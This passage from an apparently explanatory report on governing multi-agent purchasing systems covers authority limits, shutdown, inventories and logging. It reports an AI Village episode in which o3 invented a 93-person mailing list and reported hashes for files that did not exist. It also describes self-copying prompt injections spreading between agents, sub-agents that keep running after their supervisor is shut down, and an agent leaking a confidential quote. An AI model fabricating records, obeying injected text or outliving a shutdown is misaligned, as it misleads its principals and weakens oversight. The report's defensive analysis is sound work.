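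South and colleagues also want the credential to include the agent's limits so that the other party can read them. This makes sense when a booking service enforces a customer's spending limit, but in a negotiation it would let a supplier see how much it can charge. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent could avoid this problem by certifying a claim without revealing the details behind it. The purchasing agent could prove that an order for $41,000 is within its authority without revealing its limit.

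### A limit that changes during the negotiation

Authority can also change while an agent is using it. In a case Reid and colleagues work through, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000.

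Suppose the price is $14,000, the negotiation starts on Monday, the correction comes on Wednesday and the agent commits on Friday. Monday's check passes because $14,000 is below $20,000, but the same check would fail on Friday. The agent's information from Monday allowed it to commit, and the supplier couldn't have known that anything had changed. The company can't simply cancel, so it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

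The company should check the agent's access again at the moment of commitment, but that moment can be hard to identify. If the agent sends a binding offer on Tuesday and the supplier accepts on Friday, the agent can pass a check on Tuesday, lose its access before Friday, and still leave the company bound. The check has to come at the last point where the company can withdraw, so the agent's offers should stay subject to a final confirmation that includes a check of the access system.

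Reid and colleagues also recommend that the agent ask its principal before closing a deal, and that the marketplace hold each deal for a clearance period in which people can still cancel. Both steps slow the deal, and a supplier that has to reserve stock during the clearance period may want to be paid for it.

A company that prefers not to query the access system at every step can issue short-lived credentials instead. If each credential lasts ten minutes, a reduced limit takes effect within ten minutes. The agent then has to renew its credential many times during a negotiation of several days, and each renewal must apply the current limit rather than copy the old one. For decisions that need a person, South points to an existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request to the owner's device. The agent can do other work while it waits.

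A2A supports this kind of pause. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a credential or an approval marks its task as needing authorisation. The request can then travel up the chain until it reaches someone who can answer. The status does not itself grant authorisation, and an approval for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The credential should arrive through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read whatever passes along it.

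Revoking a grant can also stop work that is still authorised. Suppose two departments have each authorised the same purchasing agent, and one withdraws its authorisation. Disabling the agent would also halt the other department's orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a design that treats grants as links in a graph. Withdrawing a grant removes one link, and the agent stays available as long as an independent path of valid grants still leads to it. The company must then ensure that the agent uses the remaining authority only for the department that gave it.

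### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

The sourcing agent starts five sub-agents to negotiate with five suppliers at once. The security team notices odd behavior and shuts the sourcing agent down. Unless somebody has planned for this, the five sub-agents keep negotiating, with no supervisor to collect their results or call them off.

If the company follows the delegation rule, withdrawing the sourcing agent's grant also ends the sub-agents' authority to buy. The sub-agents can still keep running, using computing time and sending suppliers messages that need no special permission. A supplier may then hold stock for a buyer that no longer wants it.

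Reid and colleagues want a shutdown signal to pass from each agent to the agents it has started. In case a signal gets lost, each sub-agent should also have a fixed lifespan, and the platform should cap how many can run at once and how many resources they can use. South says that a company retiring an agent for good has to delete its identity in every system that recognises it, as well as cancelling its current credentials.

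The company may also need to find work that the supervisor agent delegated to others before it stopped. A2A 1.0 added a call that lists a client's tasks, so a replacement agent with the right access can find and cancel those still running. MCP dropped its list of long-running tasks in July because, without sessions, a server could not safely determine whose tasks to show. An agent that starts long jobs over MCP therefore has to store their IDs somewhere that will survive its own shutdown. Even where cancellation works, the company cannot see whether a supplier's agent has also stopped its own helper agents.

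### Leaks between principals

Northfield has quoted $41,000 in confidence, and a rival has quoted $43,000. While bargaining with the rival, the sourcing agent mentions Northfield's price. No attack was needed for this to happen, because the agent had both quotes in its context (the text the model works from) and Northfield's lower price was useful for bargaining.

Developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, and Reid and colleagues argue that such models cannot reliably track which information belongs to whom. In tests they cite, models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions. The problem worsens in longer conversations, so a short test before deployment may understate the risk in a week-long negotiation.

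Keeping the information away from the agent is safer. The company can run a separate copy of the sourcing agent for each supplier, with its own context, and let an ordinary program compare the quotes. The copy that talks to the rival can't reveal Northfield's quote because it never receives it. But that copy can't judge how hard to bargain unless the program gives it a target price, and a target just under Northfield's quote would largely reveal the quote.

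Names, account numbers and similar data are easier to protect, because an agent rarely needs to know them. It can write a placeholder such as `<DELIVERY_CONTACT>`, and a separate program fills in the real value after checking that the recipient is allowed to see it. The company cannot get the data back once it has reached another organisation.

### Instructions that spread

Agents can also pass on attacks. The hidden text in a prompt injection can instruct the agent that reads it to copy the text into its own messages, so each agent that obeys exposes the next. Reid and colleagues compare this to a computer virus. The attack may reach a company through a supplier's agent that the company has good reason to trust, and each organisation along the route sees only a small oddity in its own logs.

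One assessment they cite counted 506 attempted injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed, but an agent that gathers market news from such places will regularly encounter hostile text.

Structured handoffs help here too, since a field that accepts only a date leaves no room for instructions. Where free text is necessary, the company can have it read by an agent with no tools or authority, which passes a paraphrase to the others. Paraphrasing often breaks an attack that depends on exact wording, though an instruction can survive it. Narrow permissions limit the damage when one does. If the sourcing agent obeys a hidden instruction to buy from an unknown supplier, it can't give the purchasing agent a valid grant for that supplier.

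To trace an attack afterwards, the company can tag every piece of incoming text with its origin and keep the tag attached as the text moves between agents. The tag should record when and where an agent read the text. Moltbook at one point let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post that was harmless when one agent checked it could contain an attack by the time another agent read it.

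## Governing workflows: how errors spread and where checks go

A purchase can go wrong even when every agent stays within its authority and every message arrives as its sender intended. This happened to the company that chose a $41,000 quote, took nine days to approve it and then paid $48,000. To prevent such losses, the company has to govern the sequence of steps: who does what, what each step may rely on, and when the process stops.

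### Pipelines, orchestrators and peers

In a fixed pipeline, an ordinary program runs the agents in a set order. The request agent writes a specification, the sourcing agent finds a quote for it, and the purchasing agent places the order. Each agent sees only what the previous one passed on, so none sees the whole task. But every handoff goes through the program, so the company can put a check at any of them. The main danger is that each agent assumes its input is correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

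An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts. It could send one worker to each of five suppliers and compare the quotes they return. It has the original request and all the results, so the natural place for a check is where the workers report to it. But if it misreads the request, all five workers look for the wrong servers, and it evaluates their quotes using the same misreading.

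Peers talk to one another until they agree. They may all see the whole discussion, but none of them is responsible for the outcome, and there is no handoff where the company could place a check. It can still place one where the group acts, for example in the ordering system. Peers sometimes correct each other's mistakes, but they can also talk each other out of a correct answer. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, mutual criticism made a team of forecasting agents drop a minority view that was right.

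### How small errors add up

Suppose a purchase has ten stages and each goes right 98% of the time. The chance that all ten go right is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so almost one purchase in five contains an error. Now suppose that a check after each stage catches and corrects 80% of that stage's errors. The error rate per stage falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a correct purchase rises to

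$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{10} = 0.996^{10} \approx 0.96$$

This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, that any remaining error spoils the purchase, and that every check catches the same share of errors and never stops correct work. Real workflows break all of these assumptions to some degree. Errors tend to cluster in difficult purchases, so more of the easy ones are correct than the formula predicts. A check that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the errors that model tends to make. If each check wrongly stops 1% of correct work, ten checks stop nearly one correct purchase in ten.

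A single check at the end would do about as well if it caught and corrected 80% of the faulty purchases, since 96% of all purchases would then come out right. But 80% would be harder to reach, because the check would have to find one wrong detail in the record of ten stages. It would also come too late to prevent some of the costs. A wrong specification takes a minute to correct at the second stage, but after delivery the servers have to be sent back. The company should therefore put its checks after the stages that go wrong most often and before the steps it cannot undo.

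### Why a vote can mislead

One way to build a check is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Say three agents each judge whether a supplier is genuine, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the three agents err independently. But if they always err on the same suppliers, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. The company then pays for two extra agents that don't improve accuracy, and the unanimous approvals in its records look more reliable than they are.

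Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%. On the smaller one, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a second vendor provides less independence than one might hope.

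Later work supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting could not identify which one.

How much is a panel worth, then? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, answered this with a formula from survey statistics:

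$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if the correlation is 0 and as one if it is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, adding more such models could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so a panel might do better on a plain question of fact.

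Models also share failures in mathematics, where right answers are clear. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 problems, and all failed on the same 17. Voting cannot produce an answer that no model gave, so its accuracy on that set could not exceed 95%. Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that adding more models does little.

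The company should therefore base its check on evidence the first two agents didn't use. A third agent that reads the supplier's website will probably be fooled by whatever fooled the other two. A program that looks up the supplier's registration number in an official register can also fail, but for different reasons.

### What experiments with agent teams found

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), six experts annotated runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and the dataset eventually grew to 1,642 recorded runs. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or weak verification. The failure rates are out of date because the models were of the GPT-4 generation. The list of types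 is less dated, because several of them come from how people set up the team of agents.

That study did not isolate the effect of a team's structure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did so by giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average success rates on five of their six sets of tasks were:

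| Task | One agent | Orchestrator with workers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The financial tasks are easy to divide. One worker can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. Splitting the work this way raised the success rate by 80.8% relative to a single agent.

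The planning tasks do not split well among agents. To craft an item in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts it. The team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Agents that worked independently and had their outputs combined without being compared did worst on these tasks, with a success rate 70% below the single agent's.

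Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimated that agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator that checked their work. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, estimated from records of the runs, not how often tasks failed. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The orchestrator's clearest benefit was reducing the rate at which agents overlooked earlier information, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents to 8.3%. But teams with an orchestrator achieved about a third as many successes per token, the unit of text that models process.

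The study's most robust result is that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. But *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports an exception in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 88.8% on a test of command-line work and 91.9% in its multi-agent mode. The gain is small, and the researchers limited the team to a single agent's budget, which a commercial product does not have to do.

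Stronger models have not made coordination easy either. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios where several users competed for something scarce. In one environment, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30% with messaging and 7% without it. As GPT-5.6 Sol teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

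Unlike the company's three agents, these agents had different principals, but their situation resembles two departments competing for one hardware budget. Adding a lead agent, which directed the others and had no jobs of its own, improved the Claude teams at every size. Groups of four and eight even beat the single agent when their lead was told to rank jobs by value.

Clear procedures sometimes worked better than more communication. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent patients an appointment in a full calendar, with the facts about some patients spread over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book a same-day visit rather than offer an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call.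 Across all the clinic's scenarios, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

### The contact list that never existed

A team can also come to treat one agent's invention as fact. In AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest, several agents, each with its own computer, work towards a common goal and talk in a group chat. In 2025, four of them set out to organise an event for 100 people in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

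All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 even reported hashes (digital fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. The event still took place, and 23 people came.

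The agents had written the list into their memories, the notes they keep between sessions. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why errors stored this way are hard to remove. Within a session, an agent can compare a claim with the log of what it did. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as given.

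This is one episode with models from 2025, and AI Digest notes that o3 made things up more than the others did. But the same thing could happen at the buying company. If the sourcing agent records that Northfield passed vetting when nobody vetted it, the purchasing agent may copy the claim into its own notes, and a reviewer then finds two records that agree. The earlier remedy of trusting only tool results applies to notes too, so each note should link to the result behind it. Corrections also have to reach every agent's stored notes, since the AI Village agents read the corrections in the chat and carried on.

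### Rules about who did what

Companies often require one person to choose a supplier and another to pay it. This is separation of duties, and its purpose is that a dishonest buyer needs an accomplice. In the notation of the earlier vetting rule, the company could write it as

$$\Box(\text{pay}(x, s) \Rightarrow \neg\Diamond^{-}\text{choose}(x, s))$$

An agent must not pay a supplier that it chose earlier. Like the vetting rule, this rule depends on earlier events, so the harness needs a log that covers all the agents and that none of them can edit.

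The company also has to decide what counts as the same agent. If *x* means one running copy, copy 17 can choose the supplier and copy 18 can pay it, even though both run on the same model with the same instructions. An agent could also choose a supplier and start a helper agent to make the payment. The rule should therefore apply to roles, and to every agent the choosing agent started.

Even so, the rule protects less among agents than among people, because two agents built on the same model are often fooled by the same attack. Separation still contains an attack that reaches only one of them. For example, hidden text on a supplier's website may sway the sourcing agent, but it will not reach the purchasing agent if the handoff consists of structured fields. To catch ordinary mistakes as well, the purchasing agent should work from the original request and the supplier's quote, not from the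 sourcing agent's summary of them.

Rules should also require steps, not just forbid them. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), calling tools in the wrong order was the rarest kind of failure, at 0.6% to 4.4%. Leaving out a necessary call was far more common and accounted for more than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures. The company should require approval of the exact price, in addition to the earlier rules on vetting and the age of quotes. That requirement would have stopped the $48,000 order and sent the purchase back to the sourcing agent.

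A correct rule can fail because of timing. Suppose the purchasing agent's contract allows $120,000 in total and it has spent $70,000. Two helpers, each about to place an order for $40,000, check the total at the same moment. Both checks show $50,000 left, so both helpers order, and the total reaches $150,000. The ordering system has to reserve the money as part of the check, so that the second helper's check shows only $10,000 left.

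### Checkpoints and rollback

Some errors will get past every rule, so the company also needs a way to recover. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the damage. A checkpoint supports recovery by saving the workflow's state after its checks have passed. For a purchase, that state includes the request, specification, quotes and approvals. If a later step fails, the workflow resumes from the checkpoint instead of starting again.

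Resuming can also repeat an action that was already taken. If the program crashes after sending an order but before recording the supplier's reply, it may send the order again on restart, and the company gets eight servers instead of four. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number, so the supplier's system can detect and ignore the repeat.

Rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint. It can restore the company's own database exactly, but undoing an order depends on the supplier's terms. The strictest check therefore belongs immediately before the order is placed. Light checks are enough for earlier steps, because agents can easily undo and retry them.

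A rollback also has to return to a point before the mistake. If a mistake enters at the second stage and somebody notices it at the seventh, the checkpoint from the sixth already contains it. The company should record which outputs depend on which inputs, so that it can discard everything that came from a faulty input.

Cancelling a purchase also has to stop any sub-agents still working on it. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a guide based on the company's work with customers, reports that users expect cancellation to stop the work. It recommends defining such boundaries explicitly and testing each one before release. The guide also promotes Microsoft's hosting service and does not compare systems that follow its advice with those that do not.

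### Checking the result against the original request

Suppose an employee asks for four servers "with the same memory as the old ones". The old ones have 512 gigabytes, but the request agent writes 256 in the specification. The sourcing agent finds servers with 256 gigabytes, and a check confirms that the quote matches the specification. The purchasing agent orders them, and another check confirms that the order matches the quote. Both checks pass because each compares a stage only with the one before it.

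A final check should compare the order with the employee's own words and with the record of the old servers. The workflow has to pass along the original request unchanged, because a summary may already contain the mistake. Cemri and colleagues tested a related step that compared a team's work with the high-level objective. They report a 15.6% improvement in task success, but the step did not make the system reliable.

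Ordinary software can compare quantities, prices and dates. Judging whether the order serves the purpose of the request takes a language model or a person, and people can review only a limited number of orders. The final check has to happen before the company sends the order, because even a perfect check afterwards would only identify what to return.

### Testing the assembled system

Fault injection tests whether a workflow's agents and checks work together, which a company may not learn from testing each one separately. The company runs the workflow against a simulated supplier and plants one fault at a time: a wrong price in a quote, a false claim that a supplier passed vetting, an approval that arrives twice, or a worker that stops halfway. For each fault, it records which check caught it, how many stages it passed through first, and whether it would have led to an order.

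The results replace the assumed 80% in the earlier calculation with a measured rate. Measuring it takes a fair number of trials, because even if the checks catch all of 50 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. The measured rate also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Researchers have begun to build tools for this. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), which studies teams with unreliable members, cites one, MAS-FIRE, that injects faults into multi-agent systems. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests how agents handle false claims from their peers. To pass, an agent has to distrust the claim, find the truth on a visual dashboard, correct the faulty state and hand over properly. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best result, passed 66.8% of the individual checks but completed only 28.7% of the tasks, because a task counts only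 if every step succeeds. A company should therefore not expect even a strong model to notice by itself that another agent is wrong.

The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes a model, an instruction or a tool. A new model may do each task better and still phrase its output in a way the next agent misreads.

### When a fixed program is the better choice

Some of these risks disappear if a step does not use an agent. A fixed program is the better choice when the company can write down the steps in advance, the inputs have a known format and there is one correct result. Adding up a quote, comparing it with a spending limit, checking its expiry date and matching an invoice to an order all meet these conditions. A program does them the same way every time, costs almost nothing to run and does not follow instructions hidden in a supplier's text. Its errors are also easier to find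 because the same input reproduces them.

An agent is worth its extra cost and risk when the next step depends on what the last one found. Suppliers, for example, describe their products in different words, answer half a question or offer a substitute for a discontinued model. A program that tried to anticipate every such reply would be long and still fail often. Reid and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which tighter limits make an agent easier to control but less able to solve problems.

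The choice applies to each step separately. The buying company could fix the sequence of steps in advance, as most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had done. A program would move each purchase from request to order, check the dates and limits, and hold the only key to the payment system. Agents would interpret the employee's request and deal with the suppliers. If several suppliers need separate research, the program could start several agents at once, since that work is easy to split up. One program should place the final order because that step can't be shared among agents.

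## Governing an organisation's agents: inventory, ownership and records

The buying company has to look across workflows to notice that two departments have ordered the same servers. To do this, it needs a list of its agents, a person responsible for each one, and records that can be linked across workflows.

### What an inventory entry holds

An agent inventory is a company's own administrative record of its agents. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that one central system issue every agent's identity and keep track of its permissions. An entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

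| Field | Entry | What the company uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of IT purchasing | Knowing whom to call and who decides |
| Purpose | Orders server hardware for open requests | Judging whether an action fits |
| Model version | Model, harness and prompt versions, with the date of the last test | Finding every agent that a model change affects |
| Permissions | Places orders up to $50,000; reads the supplier list | Spotting access the agent no longer needs |
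| Data | Quotes and delivery contacts | Estimating what a leak would expose |
| Dependencies | Sourcing agent, ordering system, supplier list | Working out what else breaks |
| Review date | 31 March 2027 | Forcing a decision to keep or retire it |

A delegation contract covers one running copy of an agent for one month, whereas the inventory entry covers the agent for its whole life. The entry is most useful when something outside the agent changes. If a vendor withdraws a model, for example, the company can look up which agents run on it.

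Unlike the inventory, a directory is meant to help people and other agents find an agent to work with. It lists what an agent offers and how to reach it. The inventory also holds details that would help an attacker, and it includes agents that nobody should contact. The purchasing agent takes work only from the company's own workflow, so it belongs in the inventory but not in a directory. Microsoft separates the two in Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents. Administrators work from a registry and publish selected agents to a store where employees can find them.

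### Finding agents that nobody registered

IMDA calls it "agent sprawl" when agents multiply without central management. A company can find unregistered agents by comparing its inventory with the agents that are running. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends doing this periodically. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

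Let *R* be the set of registered agents and *L* the set of agents that the company finds running, based on login records, cloud bills and scans of its devices. The comparison gives two lists:

$$L \setminus R \quad \text{(running but not registered)} \qquad R \setminus L \quad \text{(registered but not running)}$$

If a company finds 140 running agents and can match 105 of them to the 120 entries in its inventory, then 35 agents are unregistered and 15 entries describe agents that nobody has seen running. Those 15 matter too, because the credentials of an abandoned agent may still work.

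The Five Eyes agencies also want systems to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. This gives developers a reason to register their agents, since an unregistered agent can't do much. But an agent that an employee runs on a laptop may log in as that employee, and the ordering system can't distinguish the agent from the employee. Microsoft therefore looks for agents on the devices themselves. It says Agent 365 can list the devices that run OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and let administrators block it there. Microsoft also plans to extend coverage to coding agents such as Claude Code. The feature was still a preview when Agent 365 became generally available. Such a scan finds only programs it is built to recognise, on devices the organisation manages.

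Surveys also miss unknown agents, because managers can count only the ones they know about. A vendor that sells inventories also benefits from an alarming result. Comparing organisations' lists with the results of a scan would give a better estimate of how many know which agents they run.

### From creation to retirement

The company should create the inventory entry before it gives the agent any credentials, so that no agent can act without an owner. Microsoft's identity system, Entra Agent ID, similarly requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. A technical owner looks after the agent's configuration and credentials. Helen Marsh would be the purchasing agent's sponsor, and an engineer would be its technical owner.

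A new model, tool or permission can turn an approved agent into one that nobody has assessed, so such a change should reopen the approval and trigger new tests. Somebody also has to notice the change, which is hard when a vendor makes it. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore handles this for a system that drafts reports. One technical team watches for model changes and releases updates through the firm's standard change procedure, so users don't have to deal with them.

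If Marsh leaves the company, Entra transfers her agents to her manager, who becomes formally accountable for them but may never have heard of them. In *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, Microsoft warns that no one is notified of the transfer unless the company sets up notifications. The company could require the new sponsor to confirm each agent's purpose and permissions within two weeks, and suspend any agent the sponsor doesn't confirm. According to Microsoft, Entra already works this way for permissions with an end date. The sponsor gets a notice before the permissions expire, and the agent loses them if the sponsor does nothing.

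An administrator may retire an agent only partly. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365*, another software vendor's documentation, describes a case in which an administrator has disabled an agent's user account, including its mailbox and Teams presence, but the agent's separate identity is still enabled. The agent can therefore continue to obtain access tokens and act.

The company also has to keep the records of a retired agent. When an administrator deletes an agent made with Microsoft's Agent Builder, the agent and its files are permanently removed from the inventory. If a supplier disputed an order six months later, the company might have no record of what the agent had been allowed to do. Before deleting an agent, the company should export its inventory entry and logs, and keep a copy marked as retired.

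### How far a stop command reaches

Microsoft explains that an administrator can disable a single agent identity or the blueprint used to create a group of identities. If one copy of the purchasing agent misbehaves, the company can disable that copy's identity, but it should disable the blueprint if the fault lies in instructions that all the copies share.

Sponsors can also disable an agent, but only a technical owner or an administrator can enable it again, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This is sensible because it lets Marsh stop the purchasing agent on a suspicion, without waiting for an engineer, but requires somebody with technical knowledge to restart it.

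Blocking an agent in the Agent 365 registry may not stop it everywhere. For agents made with Copilot Studio, a block applies in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in products such as Outlook and Teams. Microsoft notes that for agents made with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, it applies only in Copilot Chat. A blocked purchasing agent built in Foundry might therefore continue to place orders through another channel.

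Disabling the agent's identity would be more effective, but it could stop other agents too, because an unpublished Foundry agent shares one identity with the other agents in its project. Publishing an agent gives it its own identity, so the company should publish each agent before giving it access to the ordering system.

### Central rules, local rules, or both

A company can give the power to set rules to one central team, to each business unit, or to both:

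| Arrangement | Who sets policy | Who can stop an agent | Where delay or inconsistency arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central team and policy layer | The central team | The central team, for any agent | Every new agent and rule change waits in one queue, and a fault in the policy layer affects everyone |
| Business units with their own rules | Each unit | Each unit, for its own agents | Limits and definitions differ, and nobody can quickly stop a problem that spans several units |
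| Central minimum rules with local additions | The central team sets the minimum, and units add stricter rules | The central team for any agent, each unit for its own | Local additions are quick, but exceptions to the minimum wait for the central team |

Rules set separately by each department would not catch the two departments' duplicate order. A central minimum rule could require a person's approval once the company's combined server orders pass $60,000 in a week, so the second $45,000 order would wait. Each department could still add rules, such as a shorter list of suppliers.

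This arrangement works only if local rules can tighten the central ones but not loosen them. The Unified Policy Architecture (UPA) of Raghav and colleagues ranks decisions in a way that largely achieves this:

$$\text{Deny} > \text{Approve} > \text{Allow} > \text{Default Deny}$$

"Approve" here means that a person has to consent. Suppose the central team requires approval above $50,000, and a department allows its agent to spend up to $80,000. Both rules match an order for $70,000, and the approval requirement takes precedence. If another department denies all orders above $20,000, its denial also takes precedence.

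But the ranking protects only the denials and approvals that the central team has written down. If the team never mentioned service contracts, the default would block them until a department wrote a rule allowing them. That rule would then be the only match, and the contracts would go through.

According to IMDA, the drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels so that they don't all go through the same central review. The levels depend on factors such as an agent's permissions and the amount of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light procedure, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest can require a review of the technical architecture. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system, because actions across platforms may not have been tested exhaustively.

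### What UPA's tests cover

UPA is a design for one policy engine that governs all of a company's agents. Raghav and colleagues tested a prototype of its core on nine cases with matching, missing or conflicting rules, and it returned the expected decision each time. The median decision took 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies, 3.1 with 1,000 and 17.2 with 5,000, because the prototype reads through the policies one after another. It handled 1,860 requests, up to 100 of them at once, without a failure.

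These times are negligible for a purchase, but additional checks can take much longer. A plugin that searches text for personal data added about 2.4 seconds on average.

The prototype also uses a language model to translate requests into a standard form. The model receives only the user's sentence, and other software adds the user's identity, so an attacker can't pose as another user by writing a false name in the request. Raghav and colleagues report one example, "Read customer data in the sales database", which the model translated correctly. One example is too few to estimate an error rate. If the model mistranslated a request, the engine would apply its rules to the wrong action.

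Raghav and colleagues include governance across several cooperating agents in their proposal, but their tests did not cover it. They leave delegation between agents, automatic detection of contradictory rules and the effectiveness of human approval to future work.

### Joining the logs

When a purchase goes wrong, the company has to reconstruct what happened from several logs. Take the employee who asked for servers with the same memory as the old ones, 512 gigabytes, and received servers with 256. An investigator can start from the order and follow the references backwards:

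| Record | Content | Refers back to |
|---|---|---|
| Order 8841, placed by purchasing copy 17 | Four servers, 256 GB | Handoff 52 |
| Handoff 52, from sourcing copy 6 | Northfield's quote, 256 GB | Specification 19 |
| Specification 19, from request copy 3 | Four servers, 256 GB | Request 7 |
| Request 7, from the employee | "Same memory as the old ones" | Record of the old servers: 512 GB |

The error arose when the request agent wrote the specification. The investigator can see this only because each record identifies the one before it and the running copy of the agent that produced it. Reid and colleagues recommend logging agents' actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context. If an agent serves several people, the log also has to name the person behind each task, or the investigator will be able to trace the task only as far as the agent. The Five Eyes agencies add that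 agents should have no write access to the logs, so that a compromised agent cannot alter the record of what it did.

A company can test its records before it needs them. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished workflows to reconstruct, and measuring how long they take and how many handoffs they miss.

Even with good records, an investigator may struggle to tell which of many steps mattered, and some harms have no decisive step. Suppose the company's departments place 40 server orders in a year, and Northfield wins 36 of them because its price is slightly lower each time. Then a fault in Northfield's firmware disables nine-tenths of the new servers at once. Each choice of supplier was reasonable, and changing any one of them would barely have reduced the company's exposure.

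Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that one can attribute such a harm only to the participating agents as a group. Since that doesn't identify what to fix, they suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance. The company could make its head of purchasing responsible for its dependence on any one supplier, and send that person a monthly report of each supplier's share.

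### Approving an agent whose actions nobody can list

Conventional risk approval asks an assessor to examine every activity of a new system before its release. This is feasible for a program with fixed steps. But an agent that has twelve tools and takes ten steps can use them in

$$12^{10} \approx 62 \text{ billion}$$

different sequences, even before counting what it might enter into each tool. It may also respond differently to the same request on different days. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments, because assessors won't approve behaviour that they cannot characterise. Past failures offer limited guidance, since companies rarely publish the ones they managed to contain.

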